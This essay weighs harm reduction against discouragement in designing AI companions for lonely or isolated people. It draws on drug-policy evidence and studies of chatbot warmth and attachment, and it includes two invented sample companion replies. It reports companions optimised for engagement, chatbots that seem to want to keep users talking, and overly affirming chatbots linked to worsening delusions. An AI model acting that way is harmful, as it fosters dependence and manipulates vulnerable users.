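# Harm Reduction or Discouragement: How Should AI Companions for Isolated People Be Designed?

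## What are AI companions, and what would each design philosophy do?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing friendly, supportive or romantic relationship. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, or Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye in China. These products typically offer a character with a personality, keep some memory of earlier conversations and answer at any hour. Many people get much the same thing from a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which they may have first used for practical tasks.

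Researchers define AI companions differently. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) reserves "AI companion systems" for products meant mainly for continuing, emotionally responsive conversation, and uses "companion-oriented use" for treating a general assistant the same way. The wider definition suits a question about design better, because rules that covered only dedicated apps would miss most users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that among UK adults who had turned to AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used a general-purpose system and only 5% had used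 a product made for companionship.

### How many people use them

Published figures for adults range from 4% to 33%, and the wording of the question explains much of the spread. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users." That group included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which two thirds of the group reported. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when they felt lonely. That is about 5% of US adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

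The UK figure is the highest. In Kirk and colleagues' census-matched sample of 2,028 adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. But these people had signed up for a month of weekday conversations with a chatbot, so they were probably keener on AI than most UK adults. The figure also counts people who used AI this way only once, which is hardly a relationship. The 8% who used it weekly and the 4% who used it daily come closer to the definition.

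Young people report more AI companionship, at least outside the United States. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The figures were lower among American teenagers surveyed in the autumn of 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. There is little evidence on companionship among younger children. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, but that figure covers use of any kind.

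Few older adults use AI for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the share at 1% among Americans 65 and older and 2% among those aged 50 to 64, compared with 7% among those aged 18 to 29.

In the Elon survey, 53% of people do not regard the chatbot as a friend, 31% do, and 15% say the relationship is more complicated. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 27% valued both about equally, and 11% chose the AI. The argument over design is largely about people like those 11%.

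### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the feeling of having less social connection than one wants. Social isolation means having few relationships or little contact with other people, whether or not the person feels lonely. The two often occur together, but a person can experience one without the other. A man who lives with his family and eats lunch with colleagues every day is lonely if he feels that none of them knows him, though he isn't isolated. A retiree whose main social contact is a weekly phone call with her sister is isolated, but she isn't lonely if that is all the contact she wants.

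Researchers can measure isolation by counting a person's close friends or the days a week they have company, but to measure loneliness they have to ask people how they feel. The usual instrument is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1970s. Its full version has 20 items on experiences such as lacking companionship or feeling left out. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. Large surveys often use a three-question version with totals from 3 to 9. Other researchers adapt the scale, as Liu and colleagues did by using six items and asking for agreement on a seven-point scale. Readers therefore need to know which version a study used to interpret a two-point fall.

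The distinction matters for companions because their users differ in how isolated they are. Liu and colleagues surveyed 666 adults recruited through online communities of companion users in China. About 12% spent no days in a typical week with family or friends face to face, while 21% did so every day or almost every day. The sample represents only keen users at best, but even among them complete isolation was the exception. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who did not. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the loneliness came first, and experiments are needed to test whether companions relieve it.

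### Less use, or less harm

Harm reduction comes from public health. The standard example is the needle exchange, where staff give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, do not require them to stop, and judge the service by infections and deaths. For AI companions, harm reduction means making their use less harmful without requiring anyone to stop or cut down. Discouragement aims to reduce the use of companions or replace it with human contact.

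The two philosophies differ on whether less use counts as success. Suppose a software update cuts a man's time with his companion from three hours a night to one, and nothing else in his life changes. A discouragement designer would call this progress. A harm-reduction designer would see no result yet, and would want to know whether he sleeps better or has stopped trusting the chatbot over his doctor. Now suppose another update leaves him at three hours a night, but he sleeps properly and no longer panics when the service goes down. The harm-reduction designer would consider this a success, while the discouragement designer would think he still has the original problem in a more comfortable form.

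Knox and colleagues' definition of harm helps explain the disagreement. They call a companion harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed companion. Discouragement is based on the first comparison. Harm reduction is based on the second, so designers can pursue it while the first remains unsettled.

Both philosophies differ from a third design aim, which is to increase use. Knox and colleagues list this aim among the causes of harmful companions and cite XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. In the Elon survey, 27% of users felt that their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking. Harm reduction requires designers to look for harm and act on it, so a company would be misusing the term if it left its product unchanged and called this harm reduction on the grounds that it respected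 the user's choice.

Discouragement takes two forms. Restriction makes a companion harder or less appealing to use, through reminders, time limits, refusals or bans. Redirection points the user toward other people. ChatGPT has done both. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes adding gentle reminders to take breaks in long sessions, which is a mild restriction, and training the model to encourage "real-world connection" when a user seems too attached to it, which is redirection.

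Harm reduction and redirection overlap, so a quick look at a product may not show which one its designer intended. Needle exchanges offer people a route into treatment, and a harm-reduction companion could likewise offer a telephone number, a list of local groups or help with writing to an estranged brother. It would not make its help depend on the user accepting, or become colder or less useful after a refusal. Even a reminder at midnight could belong to either philosophy, depending on whether the designer judges it by how the user sleeps (harm reduction) or by minutes of use (discouragement).

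Two possible harms recur in this dispute. Displacement occurs when time with a companion, or reliance on it, replaces human contact that would otherwise have happened. Emotional dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life. Heavy use alone does not establish either. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, argue that relying on an AI for comfort is not in itself a problem but becomes one when it turns compulsive, exclusive or destructive of the user's autonomy. They examined 114 conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. Behaviour relevant to such overreliance appeared in 63% of them, and visible harm in about 10%. The second figure could be too low, because some harms, such as a lost friendship, may never come up in a transcript. Still, the size of the gap gives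 harm reduction some support, since it suggests that a designer might target the harm without treating every sign of attachment as an emergency.

Each philosophy also faces a standing objection. Critics of harm reduction point to risk compensation, in which making an activity safer leads people to take more risks or draws more people into it. A gentler, more trustworthy companion might attract users who would otherwise have stayed away. Critics of discouragement object that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. This objection is strongest when the user is a competent adult who has clearly said what he wants.

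### An invented widower

A 71-year-old widower lives alone and talks to an AI companion for three hours every night. He and both of the replies below are invented. Going by Pew's figures, he is unusual for his age. He may well be isolated, but we can't tell whether he is lonely from how long he talks to the companion. He might do it because he misses company, or because he no longer misses company now that he has the companion.

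One evening the conversation turns to a social club in his town, and he says that he would rather talk to the companion than join a club. A companion built for harm reduction might reply:

> "Then let's talk. You told me you were still awake at two last night and felt rotten this morning. Do you want me to tell you when it's midnight, or shall I leave that to you? I can find the club's number if you ever want it, and it's fine if you don't."

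A companion built for discouragement might reply:

> "It's good that the evenings are easier when we talk. But I'm a computer program. I can't share a meal with you, and I won't know if you fall on the stairs. The club meets on Thursday at two. Would you go once, and tell me about it afterwards? Let's stop after an hour tonight, so you're rested when you ring the club in the morning."

The second reply uses both forms of discouragement. The invitation to try Thursday is redirection, and the one-hour stop is restriction. Both replies are courteous and mention the club, but in the first he can ignore the offer without consequence, and the companion raises nothing unprompted except his sleep, which he had complained about. In the second, the companion has a goal for him that he did not set.

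OpenAI has published a real reply to a very similar remark. When a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, ChatGPT answers, in part, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It also says that the user deserves connection with others too, offers to keep talking at any time, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The reply redirects the user without restricting use, and it is softer than the widower's version because it doesn't name a club or a day. OpenAI's stated target, exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, is closer to harm reduction. The company estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment. So a company can define the problem as harm and still train its model to nudge everyone who states this preference toward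 other people.

If the widower stayed at home, his two companions would differ more the following Friday. The harm-reduction companion would have nothing to follow up on except how he slept. The other companion's designer would have to decide whether it should ask him again, shorten the evenings further or let the matter drop. Each time he declined and it let the matter drop, it would become more like the harm-reduction companion.

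## What has harm reduction achieved in public health?

Health workers faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who injected drugs and shared needles. Drug policy mostly aimed at getting people to stop, but those who kept injecting could catch HIV in the meantime, and clean needles would prevent it. In the mid-1980s, the focus in Liverpool, England, moved from reducing drug use alone to reducing its risks, a change that *Best practices for first psychedelic experiences* calls the Mersey Harm Reduction Model. By 1987 the *British Medical Journal* had printed the phrase "harm reduction" in connection with needle exchange, as Martin notes in *Historical Vocabulary of Addiction, Vol. II*. People who used drugs did much of the early campaigning, and *Harm reduction: come as you are* describes a "bottom-up" movement that grew from their advocacy rather than a policy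 handed down by addiction professionals.

The practice is older than the name. Hawk, Coulter and colleagues (2017), in *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings*, trace it back to clinics that maintained addicted patients on narcotics in the early 1900s. They wanted to describe the philosophy in terms that would fit other kinds of health care, so they interviewed 23 patients and 17 staff at an American HIV clinic and drew out six principles:

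- Humanism: staff respect patients, avoid moral judgement and accept that a harmful habit also gives the person something.
- Pragmatism: nobody behaves perfectly, so staff neither put abstinence first nor assume that the patient wants it.
- Individualism: people differ in their needs and strengths, so staff fit the help to the person.
- Autonomy: staff advise and inform, but patients make the decisions.
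- Incrementalism: any improvement counts, and staff plan for setbacks.
- Accountability without termination: patients answer for their own choices, but the clinic does not drop them for missing a goal.

One staff member described a patient who injected drugs every day and was not taking her HIV medicine. A colleague told the patient that if she could remember to inject daily, she could remember to take her pills first. She did, and the virus in her blood fell to undetectable levels. Across the clinic, the virus was suppressed in 87% of patients. But Hawk and colleagues had no comparison clinic, so they could describe the principles the clinic followed but not show that they caused its success.

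### How total harm adds up

The drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter proposed a simple way to account for the effects of a policy. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter from a 2001 report on tobacco, sets it out:

Total harm = number of users × use per user × harm per unit of use

Discouragement covers both prevalence reduction, which lowers the number of users, and quantity reduction, which lowers how much each of them uses. Harm reduction lowers the damage from each use.

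Suppose 1,000 people each inject drugs 500 times a year, and one injection in 10,000 passes on an infection. That makes 50 infections a year. The number falls to 40 if 200 people stop, if everyone injects a fifth less often, or if everyone injects as often as before but cleaner equipment makes each injection a fifth less risky.

But changing one factor can change the others. If clean needles halved the risk of each injection, the number of injections would have to double before infections returned to 50. If a product cut the risk by only a tenth, an 11% rise in use would cancel the gain. The smaller the improvement in safety, the less extra use it takes to offset it. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, point out that efforts to cut the number of users may also make the remaining use more dangerous, and that a goal of moderate drinking may discourage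 some people from quitting. They recommend judging every policy by its effect on all three factors.

Averages can also mislead, because a minority of heavy users consumes most of the drugs and suffers much of the harm. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) reports that in US surveys the number of cocaine users fell sharply, while cocaine-related emergency-room reports rose sharply. Fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year said they had sought emergency help, so many casual users could quit without much effect on hospitals. Since few heavy users become abstinent, a government has much more reason to treat them if it measures the amount consumed rather than the number of users.

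Caulkins and Reuter recommend minimising total harm, and see reducing use as a main way to do it. They also admit that nobody can add up harms as different as burglary and child abuse in a common unit. Their approach also leaves out benefits. Most people would not count the pleasures of cocaine, but leaving out benefits matters more for AI companions, which people use for comfort.

### Clean needles and methadone

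The harm reduction measures with the longest record are needle exchange and opioid agonist treatment, in which a patient takes a prescribed opioid such as methadone in place of heroin. Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024) brought together 33 systematic reviews in *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*. They concluded that needle exchange is probably associated with a 10–40% lower risk of new HIV or hepatitis C infections, and opioid agonist treatment with a 50–60% lower risk.

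The evidence that needle exchange prevents infection is stronger for HIV than for hepatitis C. *Interventions to prevent HIV and Hepatitis C among people who inject drugs* (Palmateer, Hamill and colleagues, 2022) found sufficient evidence that needle programmes reduce HIV transmission and that opioid agonist treatment reduces transmission of both viruses. Among the reviews that Tonin and colleagues collected, Aspinall's pooled 12 observational studies of needle exchange and found about a third less HIV transmission, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the better studies the reduction was 58%. Davis's review of hepatitis C had a margin of error wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm. Coverage may partly explain the difference. *Needle and syringe programmes to prevent HCV and HIV infection*, from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), reports a 76%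 lower risk of hepatitis C among people who attended regularly or had a new needle for every injection, but only in European studies.

Most of this research is observational, and Tonin and colleagues found that most of the reviews were of low or critically low quality. People who visit an exchange may be more careful than those who don't, which would make exchanges look more effective than they are. They may also inject more often, which would make exchanges look less effective. Still, studies in very different places link exchanges to less sharing, the behaviour that spreads the viruses. *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* draws on surveys of 4,897 people who injected drugs in Kenya. Those who used needle programmes had about a third of the odds of having shared a syringe the last time they injected, compared with those who didn't.

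There is also good evidence that opioid agonist treatment reduces deaths. *Opioid agonist treatment and risk of death or rehospitalization* followed 8,943 people in New South Wales, Australia, after a hospital stay for an infection caused by injecting. There were 1.88 deaths per 100 person-years on treatment and 2.69 off it. *Modeling the population‐level impact of opioid agonist treatment on mortality* estimates that treatment cut deaths by 52.8% among 49,359 people in the same state between 2001 and 2020. The first result may partly reflect who stays in treatment, since people in crisis are probably more likely to leave, and the second depends on a model's assumptions. But few researchers doubt that mortality is lower during treatment. *Mortality, Causes of Death, and Predictors of Death*, a 19-year Norwegian study, treats this as well established and attributes it largely to fewer overdoses.

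Some of this success came from reducing drug use. In Gowing's review, another of the 33, opioid agonist treatment reduced illicit opioid use by 32–69% and injecting by 20–60%. Patients use much less heroin, but they stay dependent on an opioid, and the National Academies' chapter describes methadone dependence as at least as hard to end as heroin dependence. This treatment, which has the best record of any measure on deaths, works by reducing how much heroin people use as well as by making their drug use safer, so a supporter of discouragement could fairly claim some of its success.

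### Preventing overdose deaths

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, and take-home programmes give it to drug users, relatives and others likely to be present at one. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* is a meta-analysis of these programmes, covering studies from 2003 to 2018. According to the summary in *Articles You Might Have Missed*, 97.3% of people survived after receiving naloxone, and survival was highest, at 98.3%, when another drug user gave it. Some of these people would have survived without naloxone, and the figures don't measure how many.

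Evidence that wider access to naloxone lowers deaths across a whole population is weaker. American states passed laws making the drug easier to get at different times, so economists could compare them. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found 9–10% fewer opioid deaths after such laws, though the effect seemed to come from states that acted before 2011. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) summarises work by Peet, Powell and Pacula, who looked only at laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription. They found no effect on deaths until 2016, when a nasal spray that untrained bystanders could use became available. Laws adopted after that cut deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids by 39%, but did not reduce deaths from fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids.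 The two studies find the benefit in different periods, so their results are hard to combine into a single estimate.

Large-scale distribution doesn't guarantee a visible result either. Hamilton County, Ohio, gave out 10,416 cartons of naloxone in a little over two years. *Evaluation of a large-scale health department naloxone distribution program* reports that median monthly overdose deaths fell from 28 to 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

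Supervised consumption sites show a similar gap between effects on individuals and effects on the population. People bring their own drugs and take them near staff who can respond to an overdose. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, report that staff at Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 without a recorded death on the premises. They also reviewed six studies of overdose deaths in the surrounding population. The two with proper control groups found no significant effect across British Columbia or Ontario, although the Ontario study found fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay. The British Columbia study left out the part of Vancouver with the most overdose deaths, because its author could find no comparable area.

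Ontario's sites cover less than 1% of the drug use that puts people at risk, and most fatal overdoses happen in homes, when people use alone. So a site can make the drug use that happens there much safer and still barely change total harm across the province.

### E-cigarettes

Nicotine e-cigarettes have the strongest trial evidence of these measures, because researchers could assign smokers to them at random. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025) covers 104 studies, 61 of them randomised trials, with 30,366 participants in total. Nine of the trials compared nicotine e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement such as patches or gum. About 9 in 100 people gave up smoking for at least six months with e-cigarettes, compared with 6 in 100 with nicotine replacement. Lindson and colleagues rate this as high-certainty evidence, the top grade,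 meaning they expect the true effect to be close to the estimate.

Side effects were about equally common in the two groups. Serious ones were too rare to compare usefully, and the reviewers want longer and larger trials before anyone considers safety settled.

Even with the better product, about 91 smokers in 100 did not quit. Trials that enrol only smokers also can't measure how many teenagers who would never have smoked start using e-cigarettes. A person who switches from cigarettes to vaping for the rest of his life counts as a success in these trials. Harm-reduction supporters would agree with that scoring because cigarette smoke does most of the damage, but people who object to nicotine dependence itself would not.

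### Do people take more risks when the risk falls?

Risk compensation is a reasonable worry, and it sometimes happens. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drove so much more recklessly that the safety gains disappeared. According to the National Academies, later research found that drivers do speed more, but deaths and injuries still fall overall. Some of the danger moves to other people. One study of air bags found fewer deaths in total but more among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car. Drivers do not seem to respond to safety features they can't see.

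In 1995, a National Research Council panel found no credible evidence that needle exchange increased drug use among clients, and no sign that it drew new people into injecting. Much of the panel's evidence came from drug users' own reports.

The sharpest dispute concerns naloxone. *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) used the staggered dates of state laws to compare places before and after access widened. It reported more opioid-related emergency visits, more opioid-related theft and no net fall in deaths. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), had reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. Doleac and Mukherjee argue that each use became less risky but that people used opioids often enough to cancel the benefit. Reason quotes this argument in *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving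 Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?*

Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, could not verify where the original study's Google search figures came from, found wrong dates for the laws and judged the statistical tests invalid. When he corrected these problems and added another comparison group, the rise in emergency admissions disappeared. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper* adds that fifteen states had hospital data missing for some quarters and that figures for ten others did not match the original study. Filter is sympathetic to harm reduction, and its article gives mainly Alexeev's side.

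Alexeev's case looks stronger, because an effect that depends on incorrect dates for the laws is weak evidence. His corrected result removes the main evidence that naloxone encourages riskier use, but it concerns hospital admissions, so it leaves open how many lives the laws save. There is also a practical reason to doubt that people take more opioids because naloxone is available. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* notes that naloxone puts users into withdrawal, which they strongly dislike.

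### The message, and the way out

Other critics say that handing out needles sends the message that society approves of drug use. Part of this claim can be tested, because if the message matters, more people should start using drugs. Taiwan began a nationwide harm-reduction programme in 2006. *The impact of Taiwan's implementation of a nationwide harm reduction program* reports that HIV among people who injected drugs fell steeply and that first-time heroin offences also fell, though a rise in first-time methamphetamine and ketamine offences partly offset the fall in heroin offences. Trends in one country can't isolate the effect of one programme, but these are hard to reconcile with the fear that providing clean needles would lead more people to start using heroin.

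MacCoun and Reuter imagined a drug called Rhapsodol to illustrate the rest of the claim, which is not about numbers. The drug gives half an hour of beautiful visions and a love of all living things, works only while the user keeps still, and has no after-effects. A person who would still ban it objects to drug use as such. No fall in infections could answer that objection, and MacCoun and Martin say their framework isn't meant to. They think few people object on this ground alone, since most opponents of drug use also cite its consequences.

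A more practical complaint is that harm reduction keeps people alive but neglects their recovery from addiction. Supporters differ in their replies. *Harm reduction: come as you are* recognises abstinence as the ideal outcome but accepts lesser improvements, whereas the pragmatism Hawk and colleagues describe gives abstinence no priority. Many services also offer treatment, which people are free to decline.

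Whether people enter drug treatment depends on the harm reduction service. In Levengood's review of supervised consumption sites, which Tonin and colleagues include, six of seven studies found that more people entered treatment. Jones's review of needle exchange found no statistically significant effect on treatment entry. Nobody has shown why the results differ. The amount of contact may matter, since a visitor might spend half an hour in a supervised room but only a minute at a needle counter. Entering treatment is also only an early step toward recovery.

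The complaint is strongest against methadone, which might prolong dependence in people who would otherwise have quit. Many people do quit on their own. In one sample of 406 heroin addicts, 56.4% had gone at least three years without heroin or formal treatment. But most people who start methadone could not quit on their own, so comparing them with those who did provides little evidence about whether methadone prolongs dependence.

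### When the seller adopts the idea

The doctors, nurses and drug users who built the early harm reduction programmes did not profit from heroin sales. By contrast, cigarette companies profit from nicotine, and several now promote heated tobacco and e-cigarettes as "tobacco harm reduction" while continuing to sell cigarettes. Critics suspect that the companies use the phrase to keep customers and win new ones.

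Filtered and low-tar cigarettes are the clearest case of risk compensation in harm reduction. Smokers thought they were less dangerous, and the National Academies conclude that they led more people to smoke and led smokers to smoke more each day. The tobacco industry profited from the increase.

Despite that history, some safer nicotine products can still be useful. Lindson and colleagues, whose review had funding from Cancer Research UK, found an advantage for e-cigarettes among people trying to quit. But a company's description of its own product is weak evidence until outsiders have measured who uses it, how much, and what happens to them. The National Academies' chapter goes further and suggests that harm-reduction measures should meet a higher standard of proof than others, and that governments should proceed one step at a time. If a supposedly safer product draws in a generation of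 new users, the damage may take decades to show, and withdrawing the product will not undo their dependence.

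## Are AI companions enough like drugs or gambling for the lessons to apply?

Several people have applied the phrase "harm reduction" to chatbots, but they mean quite different things by it. Aniefuna (2025), in *Prohibition Didn't Stop Alcohol Use. Will It Work With AI?*, argues against school bans. When researchers at EdSurge, an education news site, asked teachers to plan lessons with AI, some got stuck because their schools blocked chatbots, but they soon found ways around the blocks. Aniefuna reasons that pupils do the same, so adults should accept the use as unavoidable and teach pupils to handle it. Schools would be open about which tools contain AI, teachers and pupils would learn together in small pilots, and the rules would suit the age of the class. The proposal is based on conversations with 17 teachers and mostly concerns homework, and Aniefuna leaves testing it to later research.

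Scarleteen's *False Friends* comes closer to the needle exchange, because it gives safety advice without requiring abstinence. Scarleteen, a sex-education site for young people, strongly advises against using AI chatbots for any reason. But it tells readers who will use them anyway to keep sessions short, because safeguards weaken in long ones. It also tells them to check what a chatbot says before believing it, read other users' experiences of the company and put off paying for a subscription.

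Advice labeled "harm reduction" can also simply discourage use. The first of the "AI Harm Reduction Tips" in Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* is that AI is not recommended for emotional support.

Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, make the fullest clinical case for harm reduction. They write about people whose delusions began or worsened during long, intense chatbot use. The problem is known mainly from press reports and personal accounts, and nobody knows how common it is. Kumari and Otermans think restriction is unlikely to be effective or proportionate because chatbots are now part of everyday life. They want companies to make chatbots less affirming and more open about uncertainty, to explain the technology's limits inside the product, and to direct people in danger to crisis services. They also expect safer chatbots to earn more trust and keep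 people using them for longer, which they consider an advantage, though anyone worried about risk compensation would see it as a drawback.

### Fixed limits, or evidence first

The opponents mostly have children in mind. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* is a set of letters responding to an article by J. B. Branch on teenagers and chatbots. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asks for "red lines" rather than guardrails, starting with a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors. He argues that companies profit from dependence, so they won't fix it as they would a fault. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and a colleague disagree in the same forum. They think blocking access also does harm, and would instead require minors to choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of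 each conversation and then lock that role. They would still turn off the companion role below a certain age.

A public-health approach doesn't automatically lead to harm reduction either. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) draws on the public-health rules for medicines, under which a company must prove a product safe before selling it. A company selling AI companions would have to show that its product does not foster excessive use or displace human relationships. Products already on sale could be recalled, and Bernstein regards the proposed bans for minors as effectively recalls.

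Gill (2025) also wants evidence before companions spread further, but he rejects a ban for minors because it would block help when they need it. In *Synthetic companions, real risks*, written for the American Institute for Boys and Men, he calls companions "digital painkillers" that relieve loneliness but can create dependence and delay the learning of coping skills. He also describes a "vulnerability paradox", in which the young people who might gain most seem to be the most exposed to harm.

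This leaves open what to do about lonely adults. A society can ban gambling for 15-year-olds and still debate how to treat a 50-year-old who gambles. For adults, much depends on which features AI companions share with the activities that harm reduction and gambling regulation were designed for.

| Feature | Heroin | Online gambling | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the dose? | Amount and strength of the drug | Money and time staked | Hours of use, and how hard the chatbot courts a relationship |
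| Does use create wanting? | Yes, with physical withdrawal | Yes, in some players | Some early signs |
| Is use harmful in itself? | Partly; dirty needles add separate harms | Players lose money on average | Depends on the content, the hours and what they replace |
| What need does it meet? | Pleasure, relief, avoiding withdrawal | Excitement, escape, hope of winning | Company and comfort |
| Who supplies it? | Mostly illegal dealers | A company that records every bet | A company whose computers handle every message |
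| Can the supplier change it overnight? | Not for all users at once | Yes | Yes, including the companion's personality |

The obvious measure of dose is time, and for most users it seems modest. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?* describes a survey of 404 regular companion users in which 15% logged on every day and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. The widower's three hours a night would be unusual. But an hour with a chatbot that professes affection is a different dose from an hour with a brisk assistant, and researchers have now run experiments that vary how affectionate the chatbot is.

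### What a month with a friendlier chatbot did

Kirk and colleagues built a "steering vector" for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, in this case towards relationship-seeking, which meant showing personality and humour, simulating emotion, claiming life experiences and signalling investment in the user. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five doses, from cold and formal to very warm. A user can undo a written instruction to be friendly by asking the chatbot to act differently, but the vector kept its effect despite such requests. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot more relationship-seeking at higher settings, but not noticeably less coherent.

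They then ran two randomised trials. In one, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a single version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The trials also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

On a 100-point scale, people at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

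Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, and these ratings rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial. Sadness was about 6 points higher with warm versions than with cold ones, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Meanwhile, participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell. After a month, users of the warm versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that a single conversation did not produce. When Kirk and colleagues announced that the servers would shut down, 44% of participants used some of their own time to say goodbye.

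Appeal, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the warmth seems to have put people off. A company that made a gushing companion only moderately warm might therefore make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, so a small increase in warmth would move it toward the peak.

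Warmth produced no detectable gain in psychological or social health over the month. Kirk and colleagues combined standard measures of depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. Warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the policy group had improved while the personal group had not changed, though people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

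Addiction researchers look for a pattern in which people want something more while liking it less, and 23% of participants showed it. Kirk and colleagues calculate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 given warm, personal conversations instead of cold, political ones.

I would not read "23%" as an addiction rate, though.

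The classification counted only the direction of each person's change, so a slight rise in sadness and a slight fall in liking were enough to qualify. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness about an ending is not compulsion. Participants were also paid to use the chatbot on a fixed schedule. They had no chance to use it for longer than they intended or to try and fail to cut down, so the trials could not measure loss of control.

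Kirk and colleagues see limits to the comparison with drugs. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, but participants in their study resisted the largest dose. Severe addiction also continues despite damage, whereas they found a lack of benefit. They think the risk may be better described as displacement of healthier activities. Because their participants were a cross-section of UK adults, the averages could hide both harm and relief among very isolated people.

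### Is heavy use an addiction?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) warn against the addiction label in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. They would require convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning, and they say existing research on chatbots doesn't provide it. They fear the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

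Part of the problem is how researchers measure chatbot addiction. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven questionnaires, several of them adapted from work on smartphone or social media addiction. If researchers base the questions on addiction criteria, high scorers will look addicted whether or not they are. The results also vary widely. One study classed 17% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, and 24% a semester later, while another found addictive patterns in 33% of a sample of Zimbabwean students. Psychiatry's two main diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder, but neither lists a chatbot equivalent.

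Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) answer the critics with users' own accounts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They analysed 334 Reddit entries and found people describing conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop, both standard components of behavioural addiction. Some users were absorbed in role-play, some in a companion and some in asking endless questions. These accounts are evidence that some people feel they have lost control. But Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so their sample can't show how common such people are.

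The role a companion plays may matter too. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, reports that signs of addiction differ between roles and suggests stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romantic partners.

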